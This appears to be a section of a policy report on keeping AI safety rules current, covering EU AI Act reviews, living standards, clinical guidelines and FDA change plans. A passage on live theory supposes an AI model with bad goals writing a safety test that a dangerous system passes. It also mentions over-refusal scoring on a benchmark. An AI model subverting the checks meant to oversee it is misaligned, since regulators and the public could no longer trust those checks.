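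| Amend | Which parts can change, and by what procedure | The Commission can often change annexes and technical details, but core definitions need new legislation |
| Learn | Bodies that propose changes, consultation, impact assessments | Other bodies can advise, but only the Commission can start a revision |

Most of the laws provide for monitoring, but few specify what evidence would lead to a change. Six of them use phrases such as "where appropriate", which leave the decision to the Commission.

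The survey covers what the texts provide for, which can differ considerably from what happens in practice. The AI Act does comparatively well because of its yearly reviews and advisory bodies, but the Commission missed the deadline for the first yearly review. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that one of the advisory bodies, the Advisory Forum, held only its second meeting on 16 November 2026, when it adopted its rules of procedure. The texts are also easy to misread. Schrepel writes that the Commission can add high-risk uses to the AI Act but not remove them, although Article 7 lets it do both. The survey also doesn't measure whether people are safer under the laws that score well.

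### What the Commission may change by itself

The EU treaties allow the legislature to delegate only "non-essential" elements of a law. In the AI Act, the division looks like this:

| Part of the AI Act | Who can change it |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses within the eight areas of Annex III | Commission |
| Exemptions for narrow or preparatory tasks | Commission |
| The compute threshold for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Commission |
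| Whether an outside body must assess the systems in Annex III | Commission |
| The eight areas themselves | Parliament and Council |
| The list of banned practices | Parliament and Council |
| Definitions, such as "AI system" and "safety component" | Parliament and Council |

The Parliament and the Council keep some control over the powers in the first four rows. According to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, either institution has three months to block a delegated act and can extend that period by another three. Either can also revoke the power. Most of the powers run for five years from August 2024 and renew automatically unless either institution objects.

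To add a use to Annex III, the Commission must show that the use belongs to one of the eight areas and is at least as risky as those already listed. It could add a dangerous new way of screening job applicants, but not an agent that writes and deploys software, however much damage the agent did, because software development isn't one of the areas. The Commission doesn't have to review the areas until 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 112*, the Act's review clause.

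The quick procedure therefore works for changes that fit the existing categories, but the EU needs new legislation when the categories themselves no longer fit. This is reasonable because a new area could impose duties on a whole industry, and elected representatives should probably decide that. But it also makes delegated acts least useful in an ontology shift.

### The first yearly review

Every year the European Commission must assess whether Annex III and the list of banned practices need to change. The first assessment was due in August 2025, but Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI Act’s bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*, reported in March that it was still unfinished. The Commission published its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) in May.

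The Commission consulted the member states, received 547 responses to a public consultation, and sorted 3,791 incidents from a database that draws mostly on news reports. Almost half of the incidents fell outside the Act or under other EU laws. About 1,100 (30%) deserved closer analysis, and a third of those concerned the areas in Annex III. The Commission identified one potential gap in the Act, the lack of a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It left Annex III unchanged and listed several topics to monitor.

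These included chatbots that offer companionship or mental health support. A member state and some respondents had asked whether such chatbots should count as high-risk. The Commission acknowledged that most self-help chatbots fit none of the listed uses unless they also try to recognise emotions, but it first wanted to see how well existing rules on manipulation, transparency and medical devices dealt with them.

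This caution is understandable, because summaries of news stories are poor evidence for imposing expensive duties. But several features of the review made "no change" the likely answer. It covered incidents only up to 31 May 2025, almost a year before the report came out. The Commission excluded hypothetical incidents, so a danger counted only if it had caused harm or come close to it. It also treated respondents who skipped the question about Annex III as satisfied with the list, which left about 20% who proposed changes.

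Most member states that responded thought, reasonably, that it was too early to judge because the high-risk rules did not yet apply. The start date has since moved to December 2027, so member states can give the same answer in the next review, which was due in 2026, and in the one after that. A review that waits for experience with the rules also has little evidence about systems the rules don't cover.

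By March 2026, legislators and governments were already pushing for a ban on sexual deepfakes, so even the gap the review found was not really new. The ban they added to the amending regulation took effect on 2 December 2026. Political pressure triggered the change, and the review contributed a legal analysis concluding that the existing bans were not enough.

### California's review of definitions

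SB 53, California's law on frontier models, requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend whether to update the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must consider new evidence, thresholds in other laws, the views of companies and academics, and whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

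The department thus reviews core categories every year, which the European Commission does not have to do. But the department can only advise, and the legislature must pass a new law to change them. The Commission can raise or lower its compute threshold by delegated act. The EU can therefore correct a wrong threshold faster, but California is more likely to reconsider whether to use a compute threshold at all.

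One criterion the department must consider is whether developers can tell, before they train or deploy a model, that the law will apply to them. Compute meets this criterion much better than tests of a finished model do, so the department may keep recommending compute even as it becomes a poorer guide to danger. The yearly review also leaves out the definition of a reportable incident, which did not cover the hacking of Hugging Face in 2026.

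### Standards that came late

In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, with an original deadline of April 2025. According to Nannini and colleagues, only one of the seven main drafts, on quality management, had been through public enquiry by early 2026. The drafts on risk management, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity, data quality and bias had not. By then the organisations had decided to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a successful enquiry, and hoped to finish by the end of 2026.

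High-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. A provider can legally comply without a harmonised standard, but has to work out alone what "appropriate" accuracy means and risks a fine if an authority disagrees. The Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" as a substitute, but these were late too. Many countries had also not yet set up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

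In November 2025 the Commission proposed to tie the start date to the standards. For the uses in Annex III, the duties would have applied six months after it confirmed that enough support was available, and in any case by 2 December 2027. This was a rare example of a defined trigger. The Parliament and the Council replaced it with fixed dates, which are easier to plan for but will arrive whether or not the standards are ready. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains:

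| Systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit assessment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The duties for general-purpose models and most transparency rules kept their original dates.

The first standard, EN 18286, appeared in the same month, as announced in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It specifies a quality management system for companies that provide AI systems. It gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. In early December it was apparently still the only harmonised standard under the Act. Providers who follow it are presumed to comply with Article 17, the Act's article on quality management, according to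 *Horizon Scanner* (2026) by the law firm Arthur Cox.

The presumption does not cover how well an AI system works. A company can follow EN 18286 by having sound procedures for design, testing and record-keeping, even if nobody has settled how accurate its hiring tool must be. Standards that could set such requirements are harder to write, partly because the choices are political as well as technical. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how the standards organisations make these choices. Openness could slow the work further, but the delay seems reasonable for decisions of this kind.

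Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the EU delayed them without fixing them. People who want stricter rules complain instead about the systems that companies sell during the delay.

### Systems sold before the deadline

Systems already on the market at the start date are generally exempt from the high-risk duties until their design changes significantly. Under the amending regulation, a provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a system, such as a hiring tool, by that date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

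In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, Soares (2026) reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, the member of the European Parliament who doubted whether the Act covered agents, called this provision a loophole. He expected companies to rush their riskiest systems onto the market, since those would otherwise face the most requirements. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, said a hiring system sold before December 2027 might stay exempt from it indefinitely.

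The exemption existed before the amendment, but the delay made it larger. The original deadline for hiring tools was 24 months after the Act entered into force, and the new one is 40 months after. If providers launch new systems at a steady rate, the delay will increase the number of exempt systems launched since August 2024 by two thirds.

One argument for exempting them is that a company that sold a lawful product has some grounds to object to rebuilding it. Another is that the exemption could end by itself within a few years, because software rarely stays the same for long. For example, a hiring tool built on another firm's model will need a new model when the supplier retires the old one, and this may well count as a significant change that ends the exemption.

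The exemption gives providers a reason not to change a tool's design. A provider who discovers that its tool treats older applicants unfairly may have to redesign it, and would then have to meet all the requirements at once. Makers of validated encryption modules faced a similar choice when they found errors in their code. Letting providers correct safety and discrimination problems without losing the exemption would help, as would giving the exemption an end date for private users as well as public ones.

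### Air quality and planned adaptation

The European reviews are too new to show what such clauses achieve over decades, but American regulation has a longer record. In *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation* (2010), Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen searched US health, safety and environmental programmes for planned adaptation, which they defined as both revising rules in response to new knowledge and taking steps to produce that knowledge. They found only a handful of programmes that did both. Many agencies revise a rule after a disaster or a lawsuit without having arranged in advance to find out whether it was right.

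The limits on airborne particles are a good example of rules with a review clause. Since 1977 the Clean Air Act has required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits for common pollutants every five years, with advice from an independent scientific committee.

| Year | Decision on particles |
|---|---|
| 1971 | First limits, on the total weight of suspended particles |
| 1987 | Limits apply only to particles smaller than about 10 micrometres |
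| 1997 | New limits for particles smaller than about 2.5 micrometres |
| 2006 | Stricter daily limit for these fine particles |
| 2012 | Stricter annual limit, 12 micrograms per cubic metre instead of 15 |
| 2020 | No change |
| 2024 | Annual limit of 9 micrograms |

The decisions of 1987 and 1997 changed the category as well as the number. Large particles mostly get stuck in the nose and throat, while fine ones reach deep into the lungs. But a particle 10 micrometres across weighs as much as 64 particles of the same material that are 2.5 micrometres across, because weight grows with the cube of the diameter:

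(10 / 2.5)³ = 64

A city could meet a limit on the total weight of airborne particles by removing coarse dust, and its residents would still breathe nearly as many fine particles. The EPA could correct this because the law required it to protect public health and let it choose the measure. The European Commission has no comparable freedom to change the areas listed in Annex III.

The programme also produced new evidence that the next reviews could use. Industry groups disputed the studies behind the 1997 limits, so Congress paid for more research, and an independent institute reanalysed the most important data and confirmed the main findings.

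The timetable has worked less well. From 1987 to 2020 the EPA completed four more reviews of particles, about one every eight years. The review that ended in 1997 was already overdue when the American Lung Association sued and a court set a deadline. The EPA left its 1978 limit for lead in place for 30 years, then cut it by 90%. A duty to review every five years evidently does not ensure that decisions come that often, but it gives outsiders something to enforce. Under the EU treaties, the Parliament or a member state can sue the Commission for failing to act, but a charity generally cannot. Nobody went to court over the late review of the AI Act.

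Air pollution is also easier to study than AI. The EPA can measure the same particles for decades and compare death rates between cities, while an AI model may be withdrawn before researchers have studied its effects. The American record is good evidence that a legal review can change its categories, but weak evidence that it could do so fast enough for AI.

### The costs of revising

Each revision makes it harder for companies to know what the law will require. A firm that spent money preparing for August 2026 gained little over a competitor that waited. If companies come to expect delays, more of them will wait next time, and the authorities will again find that industry isn't ready.

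Reviews also give lobbyists a regular opportunity to influence the rules. Soares cites an analysis by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which found that 69% of the Commission's meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% with non-governmental organisations. Both campaign groups oppose corporate lobbying, and a count of meetings doesn't show who persuaded whom. But companies have an advantage in any review because they can document what a rule costs them, while nobody can identify the people it saved from an unfair rejection or an injury.

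An update may loosen a rule in the name of modernising it, as the lifeboat table proposed in 1911 did through its exemption for ships with wireless. The 2026 amendment tightened the Act in some places and loosened it in others. It banned two practices and gave the EU's AI Office stronger powers of investigation. It softened the duty to train staff in AI, so companies must now support their employees' knowledge but need not guarantee any particular level. It also moved AI in machinery out of the Act's main requirements and required the Commission to write equivalent ones into machinery law by August 2028. Industry groups had wanted similar treatment for other products, including toys and medical devices, but did not get it.

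The change to the definition of "safety component" is hard to classify. An AI system that is a component of a regulated product can be high-risk if it serves a safety function or if its failure endangers people or property. Legislators wrote that the old definition risked making too many systems high-risk, and specified that a safety function must be part of the provider's intended purpose. Functions that serve only convenience or efficiency don't count. The change may only remove harmless software from the high-risk class. But the intended purpose depends largely on the provider's description, so much will depend on how strictly authorities apply the test for failures that endanger people.

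### Making revision predictable

Schrepel accepts that a law which changes freely would threaten legal certainty, and proposes to make the procedure of change predictable instead. Companies would not know next year's rules, but they would know when a review takes place, what can trigger one and which parts of the law it can affect. The main proposals are:

- certain measurements, such as a number of harmful incidents, would automatically start a review;
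- national authorities and other bodies could start one too, for example a group of member states with at least 35% of the EU's population;
- every review would have to end in a proposed change or in published reasons for leaving the law alone;
- a public record would show what triggered each change, who gave advice and why the authority decided as it did.

Published reasons would probably help most for the effort they take, since they make both inaction and quiet loosening easier to challenge. Automatic triggers are riskier. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha warns that false alarms damage a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax the standard, and that indicators nobody pays to maintain end up being checked only occasionally. Letting more bodies start a review would guard against a passive Commission but also give lobbyists more places to apply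 pressure.

The AI Act already guards against loosening by letting the Commission remove a use from Annex III only if the use no longer poses a high risk and its removal would not lower the overall level of protection. The amendment applies a similar condition to the new power to waive duties that other product laws already cover. These conditions bind the Commission but not the Parliament and the Council, which can loosen any part of the Act by ordinary legislation. The two institutions could at least promise to publish the evidence that protection will not decline, as the Commission must when it removes a use.

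Any trigger based on counting incidents has a further weakness if officials count them by existing category. Harm from coding agents would not raise the figures for employment or education, so it would not trigger a review. Authorities should therefore also count the incidents that fit no category and start a review when their share grows. The 2026 amendment includes a modest precedent. Bodies that want to assess high-risk systems must now state which technologies they are competent to assess, and one of the codes for doing so covers "other emerging AI technologies", including agents. The code creates no new duties for the makers of agents, but if regulators used a similar one for incidents, they could see how much harm fell outside the existing categories.

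## Living standards and changes approved in advance

A legal review can take years to change a rule, even if it finishes on time. People revise a living standard continuously, or at short fixed intervals, under a stated procedure. Regulators can also save time by approving certain changes before anyone makes them. Both methods shorten the delay between a discovery and a better rule. But after an ontology shift, fast revision helps only if it can change the rule's categories as well as the requirements inside them.

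### The HTML Living Standard

The HTML standard specifies how browsers should interpret web pages. WHATWG, a group that browser developers founded in 2004, maintains it. In 2011 WHATWG dropped version numbers and announced in *HTML is the new HTML5* that it would no longer publish occasional snapshots and then call for comments. Since then the standard has been a single text that can change on any day.

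Under WHATWG's *Workstream Policy*, only the standard's editor and any deputies the editor appoints may change the text. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla form a steering group that appoints the editor, hears appeals and can overrule the editor. As van Kesteren explains in *Working mode*, a change needs tests and the support of companies that would implement it. About every six months the editor also publishes a frozen copy, mainly so that lawyers can check it for patents.

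The requirement for tests came late. WHATWG's *Improving interoperability* (2017) lists several earlier changes that failed. In 2007, for example, the standard gained a rule that added a line break when a browser wrote out certain text blocks. Opera adopted the rule in 2012. Mozilla adopted it in 2016, found that it broke existing pages, and dropped it. In late 2016 WHATWG began to encourage contributors to write tests for each change that affected browsers and to report the change to browser makers as a bug. Browsers then implemented some changes before they entered the standard. WHATWG had maintained a living standard for years by then, but people found errors quickly only once they routinely tested the changes.

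Meanwhile the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), an older standards body, was publishing its own numbered versions of HTML. In May 2019 the two organisations agreed to develop a single text. W3C said it was generally harmful to have two specifications that were both presented as authoritative. WHATWG now maintains the standard. W3C no longer publishes a competing version, but it helps with tests and disputes and can endorse WHATWG's frozen copies. Either organisation may end the agreement if a disagreement persists and someone publishes a competing version.

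### Why the web is an easier case than safety

Suppose an error in the HTML standard spoils one page view in 10,000. A browser that displays a million pages an hour will show about 100 spoiled pages in the first hour. Suppose instead that an AI agent causes a serious accident once in a million uses, and people use it 1,000 times a day. The first accident will happen after nearly three years on average, and by then the developer will probably have replaced the agent several times.

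A broken web page also does little harm, and developers can find the problem by opening the page in several browsers. There is no equally direct test of whether a reactor or an AI model is safe.

The web standard also follows practice more closely than would be safe in safety work. According to WHATWG's *Further working mode changes*, someone who disputes the text should show that it does not match how browsers work together now or soon will. This makes sense when the goal is for browsers to agree, but a safety standard that followed practice this way would have accepted foam loss on the space shuttle as normal.

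Even on the web, removing a feature takes much more effort than adding one, as Moon and Guy (2025) point out in *The web is unversioned*. A safety standard may have to remove things often, because a new danger may lie in products that people already own.

### Living clinical guidelines

Medicine is a closer comparison because bad advice can kill and its effects may take a long time to appear. *What could health technology assessment learn from living clinical practice guidelines?* describes the usual method. Researchers search often for new studies, add them to the existing evidence, and revise a recommendation when a pre-agreed trigger occurs. A topic qualifies if it matters for policy or treatment, important uncertainty remains, and new evidence is likely.

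The WHO's guideline on drugs for COVID-19 is a good example of a living standard. On 15 October 2020, the results of a large trial appeared as a preprint, a paper published before peer review. On 20 November, 36 days later, the guideline advised against giving hospital patients the drug remdesivir (*Update to living WHO guideline on drugs for covid-19*, 2020).

A later revision went further. The WHO's panel judges drugs for mild cases partly by how much they reduce the risk of hospital admission, and it had required a reduction of 6 percentage points. By 2023 new variants and wider immunity had lowered most patients' risk. A drug cannot reduce a risk by more than the whole of it, so for anyone whose risk was below 6%, no drug could have met the requirement. BMJ Group's *New recommendations reflect the evolving nature of the virus* reports that the panel lowered the threshold to 1.5 points,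 partly because of these lower risks and partly because the drugs had become more widely available and there was more evidence that they were safe. For a drug that halves the risk, the change works like this:

| Patient's risk of admission | Reduction | Meets the old threshold | Meets the new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 6 points | Yes | Yes |
| 4% | 2 points | No | Yes |
| 1% | 0.5 points | No | No |

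The panel also changed its categories by dividing patients with mild cases into groups at low, moderate and high risk. It recommended the drug nirmatrelvir-ritonavir for the moderate and high groups, but remdesivir only for the high group (Agarwal, Hunt and colleagues, 2023, *A living WHO guideline on drugs for covid-19 (2020-2023)*). The panel was responding to an ontology shift, since a diagnosis of COVID-19 no longer indicated the same danger.

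### Speed, workload and retirement

NICE, which writes guidelines for England's health service, has measured how long its living recommendations last. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,182 recommendations from 26 guidelines. Staff searched for evidence every week and checked on unfinished trials every month. New versions appeared an average of 29 days after staff decided to update a recommendation. Adding half a week for the average wait until the next search gives a delay of about 33 days, compared with the four years calculated earlier for a law reviewed every four years. Neither figure includes the time researchers need to discover the problem.

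The recommendations lasted a median of 739 days, compared with about five years for whole NICE guidelines in an earlier study. Recommendations about drugs lasted only 335 days. These figures do not measure how quickly the science went out of date, because McFarlane and colleagues counted withdrawals as well as updates. About 91% of the recommendations also rested on expert consensus, with no research cited.

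NICE's list of possible triggers for a revision includes new studies, policy changes, drug withdrawals, and data showing that a disease has become more or less deadly. The last trigger is valuable, and most safety standards have no equivalent. An equivalent would be an instruction to start a revision when the typical product has changed, even if nobody has yet published a study of the consequences.

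Australia's COVID-19 guideline was updated even faster. McDonald and Turner (2024), in *Designing, refining and reflecting on 3 years of daily evidence surveillance*, report that it went through 74 versions between April 2020 and May 2023, about one every two weeks, and grew from nine recommendations to more than 200. One specialist did most of the searching, which took about 15 hours a week in 2020 and 2021 and three in 2023. This was manageable partly because the guideline covered treatment but not vaccines or testing, so the specialist could concentrate on randomised trials. These hours exclude the work of assessing the evidence and agreeing on the advice.

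Fast updating can also spread mistakes faster. In May 2020 The Lancet published a study of hydroxychloroquine and retracted it within weeks because of doubts about the data. The Australian team therefore monitored retractions and removed several studies from its guideline after concerns emerged. A living safety standard would need a similar way to withdraw a change quickly if the evidence for it turned out to be wrong.

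A living standard would also need a rule for when to stop. Government funding for the Australian guideline ended in 2022, the evidence team shrank by two thirds, and the guideline was retired in August 2023. A similar guideline for mpox ended after four versions because the disease never became as serious. The criteria for choosing a living topic could also be used to decide when to retire it, so that the decision doesn't depend on funding. Another option is to slow the cycle. *How frequently should "living" guidelines be updated?* describes how the Australian stroke guidelines kept monthly searches but reduced expert input to every six months, with a faster route for evidence that clearly affected existing advice.

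A living standard that stops being updated without notice can be more misleading than an ordinary one, because readers expect the latest version to be current. WHATWG can label standards it no longer develops "inanimate". A safety standard could go further and expire unless someone regularly confirms that it still fits the systems it covers.

### Predetermined change control plans

Makers of medical AI have much the same reason as makers of encryption modules to leave a product unchanged, since retraining a model on new data can require a new 510(k) clearance or another authorisation. In December 2022 Congress created a way around this. The FDA can now authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device, and the maker can then carry out the planned changes without a new application. The FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025,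 divides a plan into three parts:

| Part | What the maker specifies |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Which changes it plans and how far they may go |
| Modification protocol | Which data it will use, how it will retrain and test the model, what results count as a pass, and how it will release the update |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, how the changes might affect each other, and how the protocol controls the risks |

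Suppose a company sells software that raises an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. Its plan might allow retraining to reduce false alarms, provided the software still detects at least 95% of real emergencies. If a retrained version detects only 94%, the company may not release it under the plan. If the company discovers that the software can also predict an emergency 15 minutes ahead, it cannot simply advertise this function, because doctors would use a prediction differently from an alarm and nobody has assessed the risks of that use.

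A plan generally doesn't cover changes to the intended use or changes that would make a device no longer substantially equivalent to its predicate. Similarly, under the AI Act, a change that the provider planned in the original assessment is not a substantial modification.

Congress also guarded against drift building up through successive approvals. Another maker that uses the device as a predicate must use the version the FDA originally authorised, not one since changed under a plan. But drift can still occur within a single device if its plan lets the maker compare each update only with the previous one.

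Repeated testing is another weakness. Suppose a retrained model that is not good enough has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If a company tries 20 such models on independent sets of test data, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

so a plan should limit the number of attempts or set a stricter requirement for later ones. Reusing the same test data creates a different problem, because developers can gradually fit the model to those particular patients.

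Change control plans work well for improvements that makers can foresee, but they offer little protection against an ontology shift that happens outside the device. For example, if hospitals begin to use the alarm to justify having fewer nurses, a missed emergency becomes more dangerous, even though the software may not have changed.

### Standards for AI that change often

NIST, which runs the American encryption validation programme, began a pilot project in 2025 to speed up the writing of AI standards. Its staff collect ideas from the public and write a "zero draft", which a standards organisation can develop through its usual process. The first topics included testing AI systems and documenting datasets and models. Zero drafts could save time at the start, when committees often struggle to agree on an outline, but they do not make the finished standard easier to revise.

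The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is more flexible. Developers can voluntarily use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, and the EU's AI Office is expected to review it at least every two years. Its safety chapter names four risks that signatories with the most advanced models must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. These signatories must also look for other systemic risks, so a developer can add a category for its own models without waiting for a new version of the code. The weakness is that a company that finds a new risk takes on work that its competitors can avoid by not finding any.

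Two years is a long time for AI agents. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that the length of tasks agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. If this continues, then between revisions that are T months apart it grows by a factor of

2^(T/4)

or about 1.7 in three months, eight in a year and 64 in two years. Task length is only another proxy, and an agent that works 64 times as long is not necessarily 64 times as dangerous. But it may well do things that the authors of a two-year-old standard never considered.

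Trout and colleagues want standards bodies to maintain detailed requirements for agents and update them after incidents. They compare this with Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to address the new dangers of electricity. An insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to notice when a standard stops working. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, revises its standard for agents every quarter. It also sells services based on that standard, so it has a commercial interest in the idea. Insurers mainly learn about harm that leads to claims, so they may overlook harm to people who never find out that an agent was responsible.

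### A benchmark that updates itself

A benchmark from July 2026 automates some of this work. Naphade (2026), in *AIR-BENCH Live*, describes a test of whether AI models refuse harmful requests, based on risks that governments have written about. The original AIR-BENCH from 2024 sorted 314 specific risks into a hierarchy with four levels. The new version updates itself in these steps:

1. A program searches 16 official sources, including the websites of the US Congress and China's internet regulator, and an AI model extracts passages about risks.
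2. Filters remove procedural passages and those that do not describe a harm the benchmark can test. A person checks the rest.
3. AI models compare each passage with the existing risks, and either match it to one or propose a new one. A person can review the proposals.
4. AI models write requests for each risk, criticise and improve them, add an appeal to authority to some of them, and translate them into Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese.

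The first update added 21 risks, including autonomous cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works). These risks came from 31 passages, 17 of them American and six Chinese. The benchmark then tested 14 models with 2,680 requests, scoring each model from 0 (complied with every request) to 1 (refused every request). GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00, but only because filters in front of the models blocked every request. The other models ranged from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

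These results show that the benchmark can distinguish between models, but they are weaker evidence that it measures safety. It does not count how often models or filters reject harmless requests, so a service that refused everything would get a perfect score. The small AI model that wrote most of the requests also graded the answers, so the same errors could affect both the requests and the grades.

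New risks can enter only at the lowest level of the hierarchy, and a person has to make any larger change by hand. The update also depends on governments noticing a danger first, and on the danger taking the form of a harmful request. If an agent destroys a customer's files while carrying out an innocent instruction, even a frequently updated test of refusals is unlikely to reveal the problem.

### Categories or contents

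All of these methods can change the contents of a rule quickly, but they differ in how far they can change its categories.

| Method | What can change quickly | What needs a separate decision |
|---|---|---|
| HTML Living Standard | Features and technical details | The scope of the standard |
| WHO guideline | Recommendations, thresholds and risk groups | The subject, drugs for COVID-19 |
| Change control plan | The model, within the planned limits | The intended use and the plan itself |
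| EU code of practice | Additional risks that a company finds in its own models | The four risks that apply to every signatory with an advanced model |
| AIR-BENCH Live | Test requests and specific risks | The upper three levels of the hierarchy |

The WHO's panel had the most freedom, and used it when the disease changed. But its guideline is advice that doctors may depart from. New categories in a binding standard impose duties, which is a good reason to let legislators decide on those categories, as the EU does with the main areas of the AI Act.

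It would therefore make sense to revise the entries for specific hazards quickly and the broad categories more slowly. The broad categories should still have their own trigger for review, such as the count of unclassified incidents suggested for the AI Act. Otherwise a standard can look up to date after years of revisions that were all made within the wrong categories.

### Letting AI adapt the rule

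Some AI safety researchers have proposed a more radical solution called live theory, which comes from the researcher Sahil. An introduction to the idea, *the effectiveness of systematic thinking*, describes it as a way to use AI to build context-sensitive infrastructure. A related framework, MoSSAIC (Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities), applies it to AI safety. "Substrate" here means whatever a system runs on or inside, such as a type of neural network or the software that gives a model its tools.

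The argument starts from the problem that methods for checking one kind of AI model may fail when developers switch to another. A theory general enough to cover every kind leaves out details that matter in practice, so experts have to adapt it each time. AI could soon make this adaptation much less work. An AI model can write each person a different letter from a description of the sender's goal, instead of filling in blanks in a form letter. Similarly, researchers could describe an idea such as deception informally, with examples, and AI would turn it into a precise definition for each new system. The definitions would not need to share a formula.

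For ladders, the fixed part might be an explanation of how ladders hurt people and what a good test should establish. AI would write a load test for a rigid ladder, and both a load test and a test of the locks for a telescopic ladder. This would change the categories themselves, and it could happen before the first telescopic ladder went on sale.

No trial has yet tested whether rules based on live theory protect people better than fixed ones. Its proponents rely mainly on analogies and early prototypes. They assume there will be a period when AI is cheap and capable enough to write good definitions but still needs human direction, and they accept that this period may be short. AI can already turn many informal mathematical ideas into formal ones, and a proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid. But there is no comparable way to check that a new safety test preserves the purpose of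 the old one.

The main objection is that people would have to trust the system that adapts the rule. An AI model that understood each situation but had bad goals could write a test that a dangerous system would pass. This problem is most serious when the rule is meant to control AI. A developer could also influence the result by describing its product favourably, as providers can already do with "intended purpose" under the AI Act.

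Mistakes would also be harder to find. If 1,000 makers use the same flawed test, one accident can reveal the flaw to all of them. If each maker has its own test and ten of the tests are flawed, an accident at one of those ten makers may reveal very little to the other nine. The total harm could still be smaller, since a flaw in a shared test affects every maker until somebody discovers it.

A cautious version seems worth trying. AI would propose a test for each new design, a person without a stake in the product would approve the test, and the product would also have to pass the existing test. Researchers could begin with past cases, for example by giving an AI model only what people knew about the Boeing 787's batteries in 2006 and seeing whether it proposed a better test than driving a nail through one cell at a moderate temperature. They would have to make sure the model had not learned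 about the later fires from its training data.

### Versions, scores and small firms

A standard that keeps changing is hard to certify against. In a discussion on a W3C mailing list, one participant reported that companies needed a testable version of HTML that stayed frozen for at least 12 to 24 months. Van Kesteren replied that anyone could take a snapshot, but it would not be stable. In another discussion, Niwa, an Apple engineer, complained that a link he had saved in February 2013 to part of the standard no longer worked.

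This is a nuisance for programmers but a serious problem for accident investigators, who need to know which requirements applied when a maker sold a product. Every version of a living safety standard should therefore have a date and a permanent address, and every certificate should include the version it refers to. Buyers could then see when a valid certificate refers to an old version.

Scores lose their meaning in a similar way. On English requests, the model Kimi K2 scored 0.81 on the original AIR-BENCH and 0.62 on the new one, and fell from fourth place to ninth among the 14 models. The model itself had not become less safe. Nor can the added risks explain most of the difference, because they make up only 6% of the new benchmark. Even if Kimi K2 had complied with every request about them, its score would have fallen only to

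0.81 × 314/335 ≈ 0.76

so most of the drop came from the new wording of requests about old risks. Naphade ran both versions on the same models, which makes it possible to see such effects. Without this overlap, a regulator could mistake a harder test for a decline in safety, or an easier one for progress.

Frequent revisions also favour large companies. Suppose it takes 40 hours to work out what a revision means for a product. Four revisions a year would then take 160 hours, which is nearly 2% of a five-person firm's working time but about 0.002% for a firm with 5,000 employees and one such product. A standards body can reduce the burden by publishing which products each change affects and by releasing routine changes together on one fixed date a year. Urgent corrections should not wait for that date, but the body could limit them to dangers that have already caused harm or are likely to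 do so before the next regular revision.
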